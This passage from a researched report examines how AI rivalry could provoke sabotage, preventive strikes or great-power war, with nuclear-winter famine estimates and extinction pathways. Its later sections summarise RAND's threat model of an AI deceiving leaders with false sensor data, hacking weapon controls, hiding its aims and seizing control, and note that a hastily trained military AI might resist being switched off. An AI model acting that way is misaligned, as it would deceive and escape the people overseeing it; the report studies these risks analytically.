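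China might not need to destroy anything. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* points out that China could hide malicious code in an American model, or merely claim to have done so, and the American armed forces might no longer trust the model.

Three RAND researchers, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, raise a deeper problem, which Hendrycks and Khoja quote. A state loses its AI programme whether it gives in to the threat or ignores it and is attacked, so it may as well continue. Suppose sabotage would stop a project four times out of five, and the government values dominance at 100. Continuing then gains it 20 on average, minus four-fifths of any other harm the attack does. The threat works only if that other harm is greater than 25, so the saboteur has to threaten more than the project itself.

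Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat is useful even against a government that won't stop its AI project. Protecting the project would use up money and time, and a threat against the riskiest methods could push researchers towards safer ones. A government that fortified its project and refused to negotiate would also reveal its intentions.

### Would a strike start a war?

Sabotage could lead to the war it was meant to prevent. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might decide that they would rather risk American domination than nuclear war, in which case their threat of sabotage would not be credible.

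Rehman and colleagues call the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the real aggressor is the state that seeks total dominance, and that sabotage can be proportionate self-defence. They expect attitudes towards sabotage to change, as they did towards mutual assured destruction, which would have sounded absurd in 1930. But escalation depends on how the victim sees the attack, and a government that considers its AI project defensive will not accept that it was the aggressor.

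In March 2026, during its war with the United States, Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. Vogt and Kollars (2026), in *Data Center Warfare*, expect the largest sites to become high-value targets. A CNAS report by Jacob Stokes advises American officials to rehearse how they might halt a Chinese AGI project, and Stokes has said that the options should include strikes on Chinese data centres. Iran's attacks came during an open war and hit buildings in third countries, so they are weak evidence of how a nuclear power would respond to a strike on its own territory in peacetime.

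### How likely is a preventive attack?

Delaney breaks the case for MAIM into three steps. He gives a 70 per cent chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence. If so, he gives a 60 per cent chance that Chinese attacks will delay American AI by at least six months, and then a 60 per cent chance that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. The chance that all three steps hold is therefore about 25 per cent.

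The same numbers imply a 17 per cent chance (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4) that China attacks and the United States does not back down. This is the most dangerous outcome, though it would not necessarily lead to war, since the United States might move its research underground. These numbers are one researcher's guesses, and the steps affect one another, since China would be less likely to attack if it expected the United States to fight back.

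Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, consider three scenarios and find the probability of war low in absolute terms. They think a state is more likely to attack to keep a monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from getting one. This makes sense, because a state that already has AGI knows more about what the technology can do and may have better weapons, while a state that fears a rival's AGI must act on a forecast. A state that achieves dominance could therefore go on to attack everyone else's AI programmes.

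Import AI concludes from this research that explaining powerful AI to leaders could make them more likely to use force, because the danger of an attack depends on whether they believe in the technology. Keeping them ignorant would not be safe either, since they would then have no time to prepare.

### Three ways to avert an attack

In a chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller sorts the ways to prevent an attack on an AI programme into denial, punishment and reassurance.

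Denial makes an attack unlikely to succeed. A state can hide its data centres, defend them or spread the work across more sites. It must pay for these measures in advance, and an attacker can still target whatever remains unprotected. A state could also destroy its rival's means of attack first, but this might itself start a war.

A state can try to deter sabotage by threatening to punish the attacker so severely that it would lose more than it gained. The United States already has armed forces designed to deter China, so making this threat would add little expense. But few people would believe a threat to use nuclear weapons over a fire at a power station, and a covert attacker may expect to escape blame. Threatening to sabotage the attacker's own AI programme may not deter a state that is losing the race, because it would gladly give up its weaker programme to destroy a stronger one.

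Reassuring rivals makes peace more attractive to them. Without reassurance, Chinese leaders who expected to lose the race to AGI might feel as desperate as Japan's leaders did in 1941. The leading state could reassure its rivals by sharing technology, opening its work to inspection, or deliberately leaving its data centres vulnerable. But they would still have to believe that it would keep its promises.

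These approaches can conflict, because a state can't protect its data centres as fully as possible and also reassure rivals by leaving the centres easy to destroy. Hendrycks and Khoja warn against fortifying data centres in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation, whereas Frelinger and Mueller want a more resilient AI industry. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* also favours resilience, along with mutual restraint and assurances, over threats of preventive war. Better ways of tracing attacks would help under almost any of these policies.

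Mueller stresses that leaders act on what they believe about AGI, whether or not it is true. Fearon may be right that AI can't disarm a nuclear power, but a Chinese leader who believed Aschenbrenner's forecast might attack anyway. Mueller therefore advises the leading country not to exaggerate what AGI will do for its armed forces. Governments have limited control over such exaggeration, because AI companies attract investors by making large claims.

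### Sabotage as a game

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the race between the United States and China as a series of games. The simplest is a prisoner's dilemma that the two countries play once. This table uses illustrative payoffs, not Root's, and lists the American payoff first.

| | China leaves American AI alone | China sabotages American AI |
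|---|---|---|
| **The US leaves Chinese AI alone** | 4, 4 | 1, 5 |
| **The US sabotages Chinese AI** | 5, 1 | 2, 2 |

Whatever China does, the United States gets a payoff 1 higher by choosing sabotage, and the same is true for China. Both therefore choose sabotage and get 2 each, although they would have got 4 each if neither had.

Root then adds "wonder weapons" that might follow an AGI breakthrough. If one-sided sabotage let a country get these weapons first, the sabotage might be worth 8 to the saboteur and −2 to the victim. The gain from sabotaging a peaceful rival would rise from 1 to 4.

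Repeating a prisoner's dilemma often helps the players cooperate, because each can punish the other later. But in Root's model, repetition makes the competition worse, possibly because a country that falls too far behind can no longer punish anyone. With the payoffs in the table, cooperation can last if both countries give the next round at least a third as much weight as the present one. With wonder weapons, they must give it at least two-thirds as much, so a 40 per cent chance that the race will end before the next round is enough to rule out cooperation.

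Fear of being struck first gives a country more reason to strike. Suppose being struck first leaves a country with −6 instead of −2. A country that trusts its rival completely still gains 4 by striking rather than waiting, but one that sees a 50% chance of its rival striking gains 6 on average.

Cooperation becomes possible when Root includes dangers that build up over time and threaten both countries, such as misuse, misaligned AI and proliferation. Suppose each country that chooses sabotage also races with fewer precautions, which lowers both countries' payoffs by 2. In the original table, sabotaging a peaceful rival then brings 3, less than the 4 from leaving it alone. If both choose sabotage, each gets −2, and either could raise its own payoff to −1 by stopping. With wonder weapons, the reduction would have to be more than 4 for the same result. Both governments would also have to believe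 in these dangers before a disaster proved them real.

### What changes if AI spreads quickly?

When AI spreads rapidly, governments have more projects to watch. Suppose a country's spies check each foreign project once a month and wrongly report a dangerous breakthrough in 1 per cent of checks. The chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 21 per cent with two projects and 76 per cent with twelve.

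Stopping one project also achieves less when others are close behind. If three followers are three, six and nine months behind the leader, destroying the leader's project causes a delay of only three months. A nine-month delay would require stopping three projects, possibly in three countries. Chip scarcity limits this problem for now, because few organisations can run enough copies of a model to automate AI research. But MAIM offers little protection against a small group that has downloaded a dangerous open-weight model.

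MAIM could even speed up proliferation. Delaney notes that its supporters might not want AI companies to adopt the strictest security, because rivals need to be able to see and disrupt what the companies are doing. Thieves could use the same security gaps to copy the models.

Yet the fast spread of AI also gives states less reason to attack. If followers stay close, the leader can't dominate them, and Mueller suggests that China might be content to let the United States build AGI first and then copy the technology. Tight security and chip controls make copying harder, and Hendrycks and Khoja warn that a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer war if it came to believe it could neither disrupt its rivals' projects nor steal their best models.

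## Could nuclear war between great powers kill everyone?

A nuclear war between the United States and Russia could kill most of humanity. But in the worst case that researchers have modelled in detail, more than a billion people would still have food two years later. Hunger would kill many more people than the explosions if enough smoke from burning cities rose high enough to block the sun. Scientists disagree about how much smoke would rise that high.

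### The weapons

The nine nuclear-armed states had about 12,187 warheads in January 2026, according to *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter in the yearbook of the Swedish research institute SIPRI. About 9,745 of these were available for military use, including 4,012 on missiles or at air bases. Of those 4,012, between 2,100 and 2,200 were on ballistic missiles at high alert. The United States and Russia had 83 per cent of the usable warheads, and China had about 620.

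The number of nuclear warheads in the world peaked at over 70,000 in the 1980s (*Extinction of the human species*). The total is still falling because the United States and Russia are dismantling old warheads, but the number available for use rose in 2025 for the ninth year in a row (Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor, *World Divided over Nuclear Weapons as Arsenals Grow*, 2026). New START, the last treaty that limited American and Russian strategic forces, expired in February 2026 without a replacement.

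### Blast, fire and fallout

The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a study that the US Congress ordered, describes the first effects of a nuclear explosion. The heat burns people and starts fires kilometres away, and the shock wave wrecks buildings and starts more fires. An explosion near the ground also throws up debris, which lands nearby within a day as highly radioactive fallout.

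In the scenario behind the largest famine estimates, 4,400 weapons hit cities in the United States, Russia, China, Japan, France, Germany and Britain. Each weapon yields 100 kilotons, nearly seven times as much as the Hiroshima bomb. The explosions kill 360 million people, about 4 per cent of the world's population. A weapon of this size flattens most houses within about 3 kilometres, so all 4,400 would flatten most houses on roughly a thousandth of the world's land. Even if everyone in the United States, Russia, China, Japan and Europe died, more than five billion people would remain.

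Fallout would kill many people downwind of the explosions, but it weakens quickly. As a rule of thumb, its radiation falls to a tenth each time the hours since the explosion increase sevenfold. Two days after the explosion, radiation is at about 1 per cent of its level at one hour, and after two weeks it is at about 0.1 per cent.

Some fallout would travel much further. The University of Exeter's *Nuclear war at Ukraine–Russia border could trigger years of global climate disruption* reports a simulation in which even a small war spread radioactive material across much of the world, but the doses would be much lower at a distance. Between 1945 and 1980, governments tested bombs in the atmosphere with a combined yield of about 440 megatons, equal to 4,400 weapons of 100 kilotons each. The tests caused cancers around the world but did not come close to threatening human survival. They took place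 over 35 years and mostly in remote areas, so a war would be worse, especially if it also damaged nuclear power stations.

### How burning cities could cool the planet

Nuclear winter is global cooling caused by soot from burning cities. It would begin when many fires merged into a firestorm, in which a huge column of hot air rises and pulls in wind from every side. Burning wood, plastic and oil would fill this column with soot.

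The height the soot reached would matter as much as the amount. Rain washes soot out of the lower atmosphere within days or weeks. The stratosphere, which begins roughly 10 to 15 kilometres up, lies above the weather, so soot can stay there for years. Soot also absorbs sunlight and warms the surrounding air, which rises and carries the soot higher.

With less sunlight reaching the ground, land would cool within weeks and the oceans more slowly. Less water would evaporate, so less rain would fall. Crops would then face late frosts, short summers and drought in the same year.

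Smoke from huge forest fires in Canada in 2017 and Australia in 2019 and 2020 rose into the stratosphere in this way and stayed there for many months. This supports the idea that sunlight can lift soot, but those fires put only 6,000 to 20,000 tonnes of soot into the stratosphere. Studies of nuclear war model the effects of 5 million to 150 million tonnes.

### How many people could starve?

The best-known famine estimates come from a 2022 paper in *Nature Food* by Xia and colleagues. *Extinction of the human species* quotes their main findings that more than 2 billion people could die after a war between India and Pakistan, and more than 5 billion after one between the United States and Russia.

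Xia and colleagues used a climate model to calculate how six different amounts of soot would change temperature, rain and sunlight. They then put the results into a crop model covering maize, rice, wheat and soybeans, and into a model of ocean fisheries. The sea would cool less than the land, but fish could not make up for lost harvests because wild sea fish provide only about 0.5 per cent of the world's calories.

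| Soot (million tonnes) | Weapons used | Direct deaths | People without food after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 of 15 kilotons | 27 million | 255 million |
| 16 | 250 of 15 kilotons | 52 million | 926 million |
| 47 | 500 of 100 kilotons | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| 150 | 4,400 of 100 kilotons | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

The first three rows are wars between India and Pakistan. In the smallest war, the world's crops provide 7 per cent fewer calories over the first five years. In the largest war, they provide about 90 per cent fewer in the third and fourth years, and the average temperature over farmland falls by up to 14.8°C.

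The numbers in the last column depend on assumptions about how people would react. Xia and colleagues assume that all international food trade stops, that people eat all stored food in the first year, and that farmers redirect to people half of the grain they now feed to animals. They also assume that each country gives 1,911 kilocalories a day to as many people as it can and nothing to everyone else.

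The assumption about trade largely explains the deaths in the smallest war. In the same model, ending trade without a war would leave about 5 per cent of people without enough food if farmers kept feeding grain to animals as they do now. The smallest war leaves 4 per cent without enough, because farmers divert some of that grain to people. If countries shared food equally, everyone could eat after that war. Everyone could eat even with 47 million tonnes of soot if people also ate all the crops that now go to animals and households wasted no food. With 150 million tonnes, sharing would not be enough, because the world would have only about a fifth of its normal food in the second year.

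The estimates could also be too low. They count deaths only to the end of the second year, before harvests reach their lowest point. They also leave out shortages of fuel and fertiliser, and damage to the ozone layer, which would let more ultraviolet light reach crops and people. *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2026) finds that even a war between India and Pakistan would cause thousands of additional deaths from ultraviolet light, a small number compared with the deaths from famine.

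### Would the soot rise high enough?

The main challenge to these estimates comes from Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons. *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange* (Reisner et al., 2018) studied a war in which India and Pakistan each use fifty 15-kiloton weapons. With 5 million tonnes of soot placed directly in the air at 9 to 13 kilometres, its climate model produced much the same cooling as earlier studies. The disagreement is therefore mainly about how much soot the fires would send that high.

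The Los Alamos team also simulated the fires themselves, which produced about 3.7 million tonnes of soot. The vast majority of it stayed below about 12 kilometres, where rain quickly removed it. No simulation produced a nuclear winter.

Alan Robock, Owen Toon and colleagues, who had done much of the earlier research, objected that the simulated fires had too little fuel and too much wind. They also said the simulation was too short and left out the heat that water vapour releases when it forms clouds, which would push smoke higher. In their 2019 *Reply to Comment by Robock et al*, Reisner and colleagues ran more simulations with different amounts of fuel. They argued that the simulated wind was too weak to prevent a firestorm and that most of the soot able to reach the upper atmosphere appears early. They agreed that the effect of clouds needed more research and that their simulation had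 not produced a firestorm, but said a firestorm was unlikely in Indian and Pakistani cities, where most buildings are concrete.

The bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki provide little evidence about whether nuclear weapons would start firestorms in modern cities. Only the Hiroshima bomb started one, and both cities had many more wooden buildings than most cities do today.

The Los Alamos results are less informative about a war between great powers. A commenter in the online discussion *A non-alarmist model of nuclear winter* points out that the team studied only small fission bombs, whereas American and Russian weapons are usually much more powerful. American cities also contain a lot of wood. *COMBUST* (Uhl, Cook and colleagues, 2025) mapped everything in American buildings and cars that could burn and found about 21 tonnes per person, compared with the 11 tonnes that earlier soot estimates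 used for rich countries. Single-family houses account for about 16 of the 21 tonnes. Robock and Toon are among the co-authors, but the data come mainly from satellite images and property records, which anyone can check against other sources.

In a rough calculation, the amount of soot reaching the stratosphere depends more on the share that rises that high than on the fuel per person, so more fuel alone doesn't settle the question. Suppose fires burn areas where 500 million people live, with 11 tonnes of fuel per person, and 2 per cent of the fuel turns into soot, making 110 million tonnes. If 80 per cent of the soot reaches the stratosphere, that is 88 million tonnes, but if only 10 per cent does, it is 11 million. Assuming 21 tonnes of fuel per person would nearly double both results, whereas the difference between 10 and 80 per cent is eightfold.

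Researchers also disagree about how long the soot would stay up. In *Unexpected land-surface warming following a low-to-moderate forcing hypothetical nuclear war*, Cheung, Kushner and colleagues (2025) simulated the effects of 12 to 24 million tonnes of soot, using a Canadian climate model that other teams had not used for this purpose. In their simulations, more than two-thirds of the soot was gone within a year, compared with less than a third in earlier studies. With 24 million tonnes, the world was only about 0.6°C cooler six to fifteen years after the war. With 12 million, it warmed slightly in the first summer because soot in the lower atmosphere trapped heat.

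If the Canadian model is right, medium-sized wars would cause much less famine than Xia and colleagues predict. But it represents the stratosphere coarsely and became unstable with more than about 40 million tonnes of soot, so it can't simulate the worst case. The model also suggests that large wars are disproportionately bad. Doubling the soot from 12 to 24 million tonnes put more than 2.5 times as much into the upper atmosphere, because thicker soot absorbed more heat and rose higher.

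Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, observes that since the 1980s university scientists have tended to predict severe cooling, while scientists at the weapons laboratories have tended to doubt it. Ross thinks the laboratories have an interest in doubting it, because a country whose own attack would ruin its harvests can't credibly threaten to strike first. Many of the university scientists hope their work will discourage nuclear war, but neither group's motives are evidence of how high the soot would rise.

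### What the official reviews add

The National Academies committee considered the physics of the climate fairly well understood. It found the greatest uncertainty in how cities would burn and how people and economies would respond. The committee did no new modelling and did not say which side was right. It left out fallout, which was outside its remit.

The National Academies committee's scenarios suggest that 150 million tonnes of soot is an extreme case. Its largest war involves 2,000 warheads, fewer than half the 4,400 that Xia and colleagues used, because the committee assumes that each country fires only half its stockpile and keeps the rest in case another country attacks. Many of the warheads would also hit missile silos and bases rather than cities. In the 4,400-warhead scenario, every weapon hits an urban target, and the total exceeds the 4,012 warheads deployed worldwide in January.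 A war today would therefore probably put much less than 150 million tonnes of soot into the stratosphere. It could still put up tens of millions, which might be enough to starve more than a billion people.

A United Nations panel of 21 scientists is preparing the next major review of the effects of nuclear war. It will report to the General Assembly in 2027 and will cover radiation as well as climate, farming and public health, according to *Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War*, a page from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA). The Japan Times reported that after the panel's first meeting, in September 2025, its co-deputy chair Masao Tomonaga, a doctor who survived the bombing of Nagasaki, said he hoped to show that "a nuclear war would annihilate the human race". None of the published famine estimates supports a conclusion that strong.

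### Where could people still grow food?

To kill everyone, a nuclear winter would have to end food production almost everywhere. A million people need only about one eight-thousandth of the food the world now eats, so even a few surviving farming regions would be enough to prevent extinction.

Australia and New Zealand are the most promising places to survive. Both are far from the likely targets, and the surrounding ocean would keep them warmer than the middle of a northern continent. In the 150-million-tonne scenario, Australia could still feed its people, mostly on wheat, while the United States, Russia and China each lost about 99 per cent of their food. Xia and colleagues warn that refugees would probably arrive from Asia. The finding that Australia could feed itself also depends on one crop model, in which Australian wheat does well in cooler weather.

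New Zealand would lose more. *Resilience to abrupt global catastrophic risks disrupting trade*, a study of farming in and around one of its cities, uses crop yields 8 per cent below normal for the smallest soot scenario and 61 per cent for the largest. The country usually exports most of its food, so it might still be able to feed its 5 million people. But its farms mainly produce milk and meat, so much of the land would have to switch to growing crops. *Mathematical optimization of frost resistant crop production to ensure food supply* looks for combinations of hardy crops that could feed the country if all trade stopped, even with Australia.

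Isolation also causes problems, because neither country could easily replace imported fuel, machines and medicines. *No Place to Hide?* finds Australia generally more resilient than most regions to global catastrophes, but unusually exposed to droughts, floods and bushfires. A severe drought during a nuclear winter could ruin the wheat harvest on which the most hopeful estimates depend.

People could also eat food that needs little sunlight. The engineer David Denkenberger helped found ALLFED, an organisation that plans how to feed the world after such a disaster. Researchers have studied seaweed, sugar made from wood and other plant fibre, and protein from bacteria that live on natural gas. *Nutrition in Abrupt Sunlight Reduction Scenarios* presents balanced diets made from such foods for a winter caused by 150 million tonnes of soot.

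Factories for sugar and protein need electricity, spare parts and skilled workers, so they would be hard to build quickly after a war that destroyed much of the world's industry. Seaweed farms and hardy crops are simpler to set up. *Nuclear war, nuclear winter, and the food system* calls for small field trials under simulated nuclear-winter conditions to test whether the crops grow as well as the models predict. Resilient foods could save billions of lives, but they matter less for preventing extinction, because a small population might survive on ordinary farming and fishing.

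### How many survivors would be enough?

Very small populations lose genetic diversity. If N adults have children, chance alone removes about 1/(2N) of the remaining diversity in each generation. With 50 parents, the loss is 1 per cent a generation, and with 500 it is 0.1 per cent. Conservation biologists have long used 50 parents as a rough minimum for avoiding serious inbreeding in the short run and 500 for keeping a species healthy in the long run, though some think both numbers should be twice as high. The whole population would have to be several times larger, since it includes children, old people and adults who never become parents.

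Human populations have survived at about this size. Rising seas cut Tasmania off from the Australian mainland more than 10,000 years ago, and its people, probably only a few thousand, lived there without outside contact until Europeans arrived. But the Tasmanians already knew how to live without trade or industry, and a few thousand city dwellers might starve before they learned.

Rebuilding an industrial society would take many more people, and nobody knows how many. Australia and New Zealand have more than 30 million people between them, along with steelworks, power stations and universities. If most of those people survived, they could probably keep using much of today's knowledge, although they would lack products such as advanced chips. If only scattered villages survived, recovery might take centuries, and another disaster during that time could kill everyone left.

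### Would rivalry over AI make the war larger?

A state that feared an AI-assisted disarming strike might build more warheads so that some would survive. The United States and Russia could quickly deploy more. The United States has about 1,930 warheads in reserve, and both countries could load more onto the missiles they already have, as The Washington Times (2026) reports. China has a seventh as many warheads as Russia, but it now has more launchers for intercontinental missiles than either Russia or the United States, which gives it room to add warheads.

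Soot would probably increase more slowly than the number of weapons used. In Xia and colleagues' scenarios, 500 weapons of 100 kilotons produce 47 million tonnes of soot, while 4,400 of the same size produce only about three times as much, because the first weapons hit the densest cities and later ones hit places with less to burn. The National Academies add that once smoke is thick enough, more of it may have little further effect on sunlight. Even a war fought with the stockpiles of the 1980s, which were several times larger than today's, would have left most of the Southern Hemisphere's farmland untouched by the explosions themselves.

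Changes in targeting could matter more than the number of warheads. A country that used AI to find missile silos and mobile launchers might aim at those and burn fewer cities, though explosions at ground level would cause more fallout. The country it attacked might target cities instead, because a government with only 20 missiles left could destroy 20 cities but do little damage to its enemy's forces.

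AI could also increase the share of warheads that countries fire. The National Academies assume that countries would fire half of them, which presupposes that leaders have time to hold some back. If a government thought it was about to lose its weapons, it might launch nearly all of them within minutes. Kristensen and Korda think armed forces now use AI mainly to support their nuclear forces, for example in maintenance and training, not to decide on launches.

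All of the National Academies' scenarios take place in the Northern Hemisphere, but in a war over AI, a country might also attack data centres in Australia to destroy its rival's computing power. Such attacks would kill many people in one of the best refuges but leave most of its farmland usable. Killing the survivors on remote farms and islands would require something that spreads by itself, such as an engineered disease.

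## How else could such a war lead to extinction, and how likely is it?

A war between great powers would be more likely to kill everyone through an engineered disease or a loss of control over AI than through nuclear weapons alone. Each of these outcomes is improbable, but nobody knows how improbable. Estimates of the risk from nuclear war over roughly the next century, as listed by the Forecasting Research Institute, range from about 1 in 20,000 to more than 1 in 100.

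### RAND's search for an extinction scenario

*On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, published by RAND in May 2025 and written by Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon, examines whether an AI that tried to kill every human being could succeed, but not whether any AI would try. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Vermeer says the team started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people are so adaptable, numerous and widely spread. The team examined scenarios involving nuclear weapons, pathogens and geoengineering, meaning deliberately heating the planet.

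The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) summarises three ways the RAND team thought AI could cause a nuclear war. A government could give AI a part in launch decisions, an AI could deceive leaders with propaganda or false sensor data, or it could break into the control systems. But even if an AI fired all of the world's 12,000 or so warheads, Vermeer expects some people to survive. The fires would make less ash than the impact that wiped out the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all usable farmland. Much less ash than that impact made could still ruin harvests for years, so the comparison is weak evidence, but the famine studies also predict survivors. The team found "no plausible way" for AI to cause extinction through nuclear war.

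A pathogen could come closer to causing extinction. If a disease infected everyone and killed 99.99 per cent of them, about 800,000 of the world's 8.2 billion people would survive. Vermeer thinks a few thousand survivors could eventually revive the species. To leave fewer than 5,000 people alive, the disease would have to kill 99.99994 per cent.

The team thought someone could probably design a combination of pathogens that killed nearly everyone infected. Suppose three diseases each kill 99 per cent of the people who catch them, and surviving one gives no protection against the others. If everybody caught all three, only one person in a million would live, or about 8,200 people. But many communities would isolate themselves, and if one person in a thousand avoided infection, about 8 million would survive however deadly the diseases were. To cause extinction, an AI would therefore have to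 find and kill the isolated groups afterwards. The team could not tell whether this scenario was likely, but did not rule it out.

The team considered only the third route, the release of certain industrial gases, a true extinction threat. These gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred million tonnes, less than the world's yearly output of plastic, could make the whole planet too hot to live on. But the team could not say how AI would help, and that quantity is enormous for such chemicals. The world releases only about 9,000 tonnes a year of sulphur hexafluoride, one of the most powerful. The gases would also be useless as a weapon of war because they would kill the attacker's own people.

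According to the team, an AI would need four things to cause extinction by any route:

- the goal of killing everyone
- control of key physical systems, such as missiles or chemical plants
- the ability to persuade people to help and to hide what it was doing
- the ability to keep running without human maintainers

The last matters because power stations and data centres would shut down once enough people had died, and the AI would shut down with them. Vermeer still finds it plausible that someone could build an AI with all four, perhaps unintentionally.

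The team concluded that extinction was implausible unless someone deliberately tried to cause it. Governments at war want to defeat their enemies and survive, so if the team is right, extinction through an ordinary war looks very unlikely. But an AI that escaped control during the war might have other goals.

### Does an AI have to kill everyone at once?

The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns on such dangers, replied in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* that conquerors rarely kill everyone in the territory they want. In 1940 the German bombing of Rotterdam killed 1,150 people, about 0.01 per cent of the Dutch population, and the country surrendered. An AI could likewise take control after killing relatively few people, and then cause extinction by any method over any length of time. It could pay people to do the work, or order a few people to build weapons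 and lie to them about the purpose.

One reader objected that this changed the question, because RAND had studied methods of killing and the reply did not offer a better one. The Observatory answered that control makes every method easier. This is a good answer to RAND's strongest argument about disease, because an isolated village that survived an epidemic could hardly outlast a power that ruled the rest of the world for centuries.

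But the reply assumes the hardest step, taking control. The Netherlands surrendered to a large invading army after five days, but its government continued the war from London. An AI without an army would need some other way to make people obey. It would also need a reason to kill them after they had stopped resisting. A victorious human government would usually want to keep them alive to work and pay taxes.

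AI might also gain control without any conquest. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Benjamin Boudreaux describes work with Alvin Moon, who co-wrote the extinction report, on how people might gradually lose the ability to make their own choices. Each step could feel like a convenience, and there might be no clear moment when people could see they had lost control.

### Disease as a weapon of war

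War gives governments a reason to make pathogens that nobody would otherwise make. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 but kept developing biological weapons for decades. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Anthrax doesn't spread from person to person, but smallpox does, and a Soviet weapons test probably caused a smallpox outbreak that killed three people in the town of Aralsk in 1971.

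In 80,000 Hours' *Great power conflict*, Stephen Clare describes how such a war, or the fear of one, could lead to a much larger disaster. A government that fears war builds up a biological arsenal. A pathogen then escapes by accident, or a government that is about to lose releases it in a desperate attempt to win, and the disease spreads around the world before anyone has a vaccine. War also makes an accident more likely, because laboratory staff work in a hurry and bombs may hit the laboratory.

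To cause extinction, the disease would still have to reach almost every community on Earth, which is very hard to do by accident. A government planning to release a disease would also try to vaccinate its own people first, and they would survive if the vaccine worked. If the virus changed and the vaccine failed, the attack could kill hundreds of millions in the attacker's own country, but remote places would still have time to close their borders.

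### Several catastrophes at once

A disease would not have to be as deadly to cause extinction if another disaster had already killed most people. Vermeer and colleagues write that a pathogen might not have to stay more than 99 per cent lethal if someone also fired nuclear weapons at the remaining population centres. A nuclear war could also help an epidemic spread by destroying hospitals and vaccine factories, and by driving hungry refugees into crowded camps.

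The death toll would still be far short of extinction. If war and famine left a billion people alive, a disease that killed 99 per cent of them would leave 10 million. To leave fewer than 5,000, it would have to kill more than 99.9995 per cent.

The weakest assumption in this chain is that the second disaster would reach the survivors of the first. The safest places in a nuclear winter are also among the easiest to protect against disease. New Zealand, for example, kept Covid-19 almost entirely out for much of 2020 and 2021 by closing its borders. A war that stopped most air travel would also slow an epidemic. Refugees could carry the disease to islands like New Zealand, but few boats could cross thousands of kilometres of ocean after ports had run out of fuel.

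Larger arsenals would make combined disasters worse. *Nuclear war is unlikely to cause human extinction* limits its claim to present arsenals and concedes that the risk could rise significantly if states built more or different nuclear weapons and used them together with other weapons of mass destruction.

### War without limits on AI

Even an AI that obeyed its owners could make a war deadlier. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview and analysis of transformative AI misuse* lists an extinction-level war fought with obedient AI as a danger separate from AI takeover. Such a war would cause extinction only if people kept giving orders to kill until nobody was left, or started something they couldn't stop.

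People could also lose control of AI without anyone giving such orders. A government that feared defeat might take over its AI companies, cut short their safety tests and put new models in charge of drones, factories and weapons research. If one of those models had goals its makers didn't intend, it might resist being switched off. *How bad could a war get?* adds that states would probably develop military AI in secret and connect it to weapons such as drones and missiles. Because of the secrecy, fewer outsiders could notice if something was wrong.

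People fighting a war would give an AI several of the abilities on RAND's list. Armies would connect it to weapons, people would expect it to deceive and keep secrets, and automated factories would reduce its need for human workers. In peacetime, it would have to obtain these abilities without alarming anyone.

An AI would still need a goal that led it to kill everyone, and nobody knows how likely hurried training is to produce one. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that Anthropic researchers warned publicly in September 2026 that rogue superintelligence could destroy humanity. One of them, Jacob Coxon, wrote, "No other human activity poses this level of danger."

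A nuclear war might protect people from this outcome by destroying the data centres, power stations and chip factories that an AI depends on. A short war, or just the fear of one, would be more dangerous if it left industry intact and put a hastily built superintelligence in charge of it.

### Collapse without recovery

Survivors of a war might never rebuild industrial society, because they would spend their time finding food, and engineers and doctors would die without training successors. Vermeer and colleagues think the next disaster could then carry a high risk of extinction, even if enough people survived the war itself.

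Rebuilding would be far harder than after the Second World War. The United States spent about $150 billion in today's money on the Marshall Plan for western Europe, and total reconstruction cost trillions. After a much larger war, there might be no rich country left to pay. Clare still guesses that humanity would eventually recover, though it could take a very long time.

A permanent failure to recover is the hardest part to believe. People invented farming independently in several parts of the world, and survivors would have books, tools and huge amounts of scrap metal that the first farmers lacked. They would have less coal and oil near the surface, which could slow a second industrial revolution but probably wouldn't prevent one.

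Suppose recovery took 1,000 years. If the survivors faced a yearly extinction risk of 1 in 10,000, they would have roughly a 10 per cent chance of dying out before they recovered. At 1 in 100,000 a year, the chance would be 1 per cent. Natural disasters alone probably pose a yearly risk no higher than 1 in 100,000, because our species has lasted about 300,000 years, mostly in small groups. Weapons and engineered diseases left over from the war could raise the risk.

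### War as a risk factor

Because of these routes, a count of deaths from the fighting and the famine leaves out much of the danger. A great-power war can be both a direct risk to humanity's future and a risk factor, a distinction the philosopher Toby Ord draws in *The Precipice* (2020). A direct risk, such as an engineered pandemic, can destroy that future by itself, while a risk factor makes other disasters more likely, much as smoking makes heart disease more likely.

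*Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (2024) lists Ord's estimates for the next 100 years: about 1 in 10 for AI that doesn't share human goals, 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics and 1 in 1,000 for nuclear war. The paper calls these chances of extinction, but Ord was estimating existential catastrophe, which also includes permanent collapse and permanent tyranny.

Ord put the total existential risk at about 1 in 6, and guessed that a tenth of it would disappear if the great powers were certain not to fight one another. That makes great-power war responsible for about 1.7 percentage points of risk, 17 times his figure for nuclear war. Both numbers are rough judgements, but if they are about right, the indirect effects of war could matter more than the direct ones.

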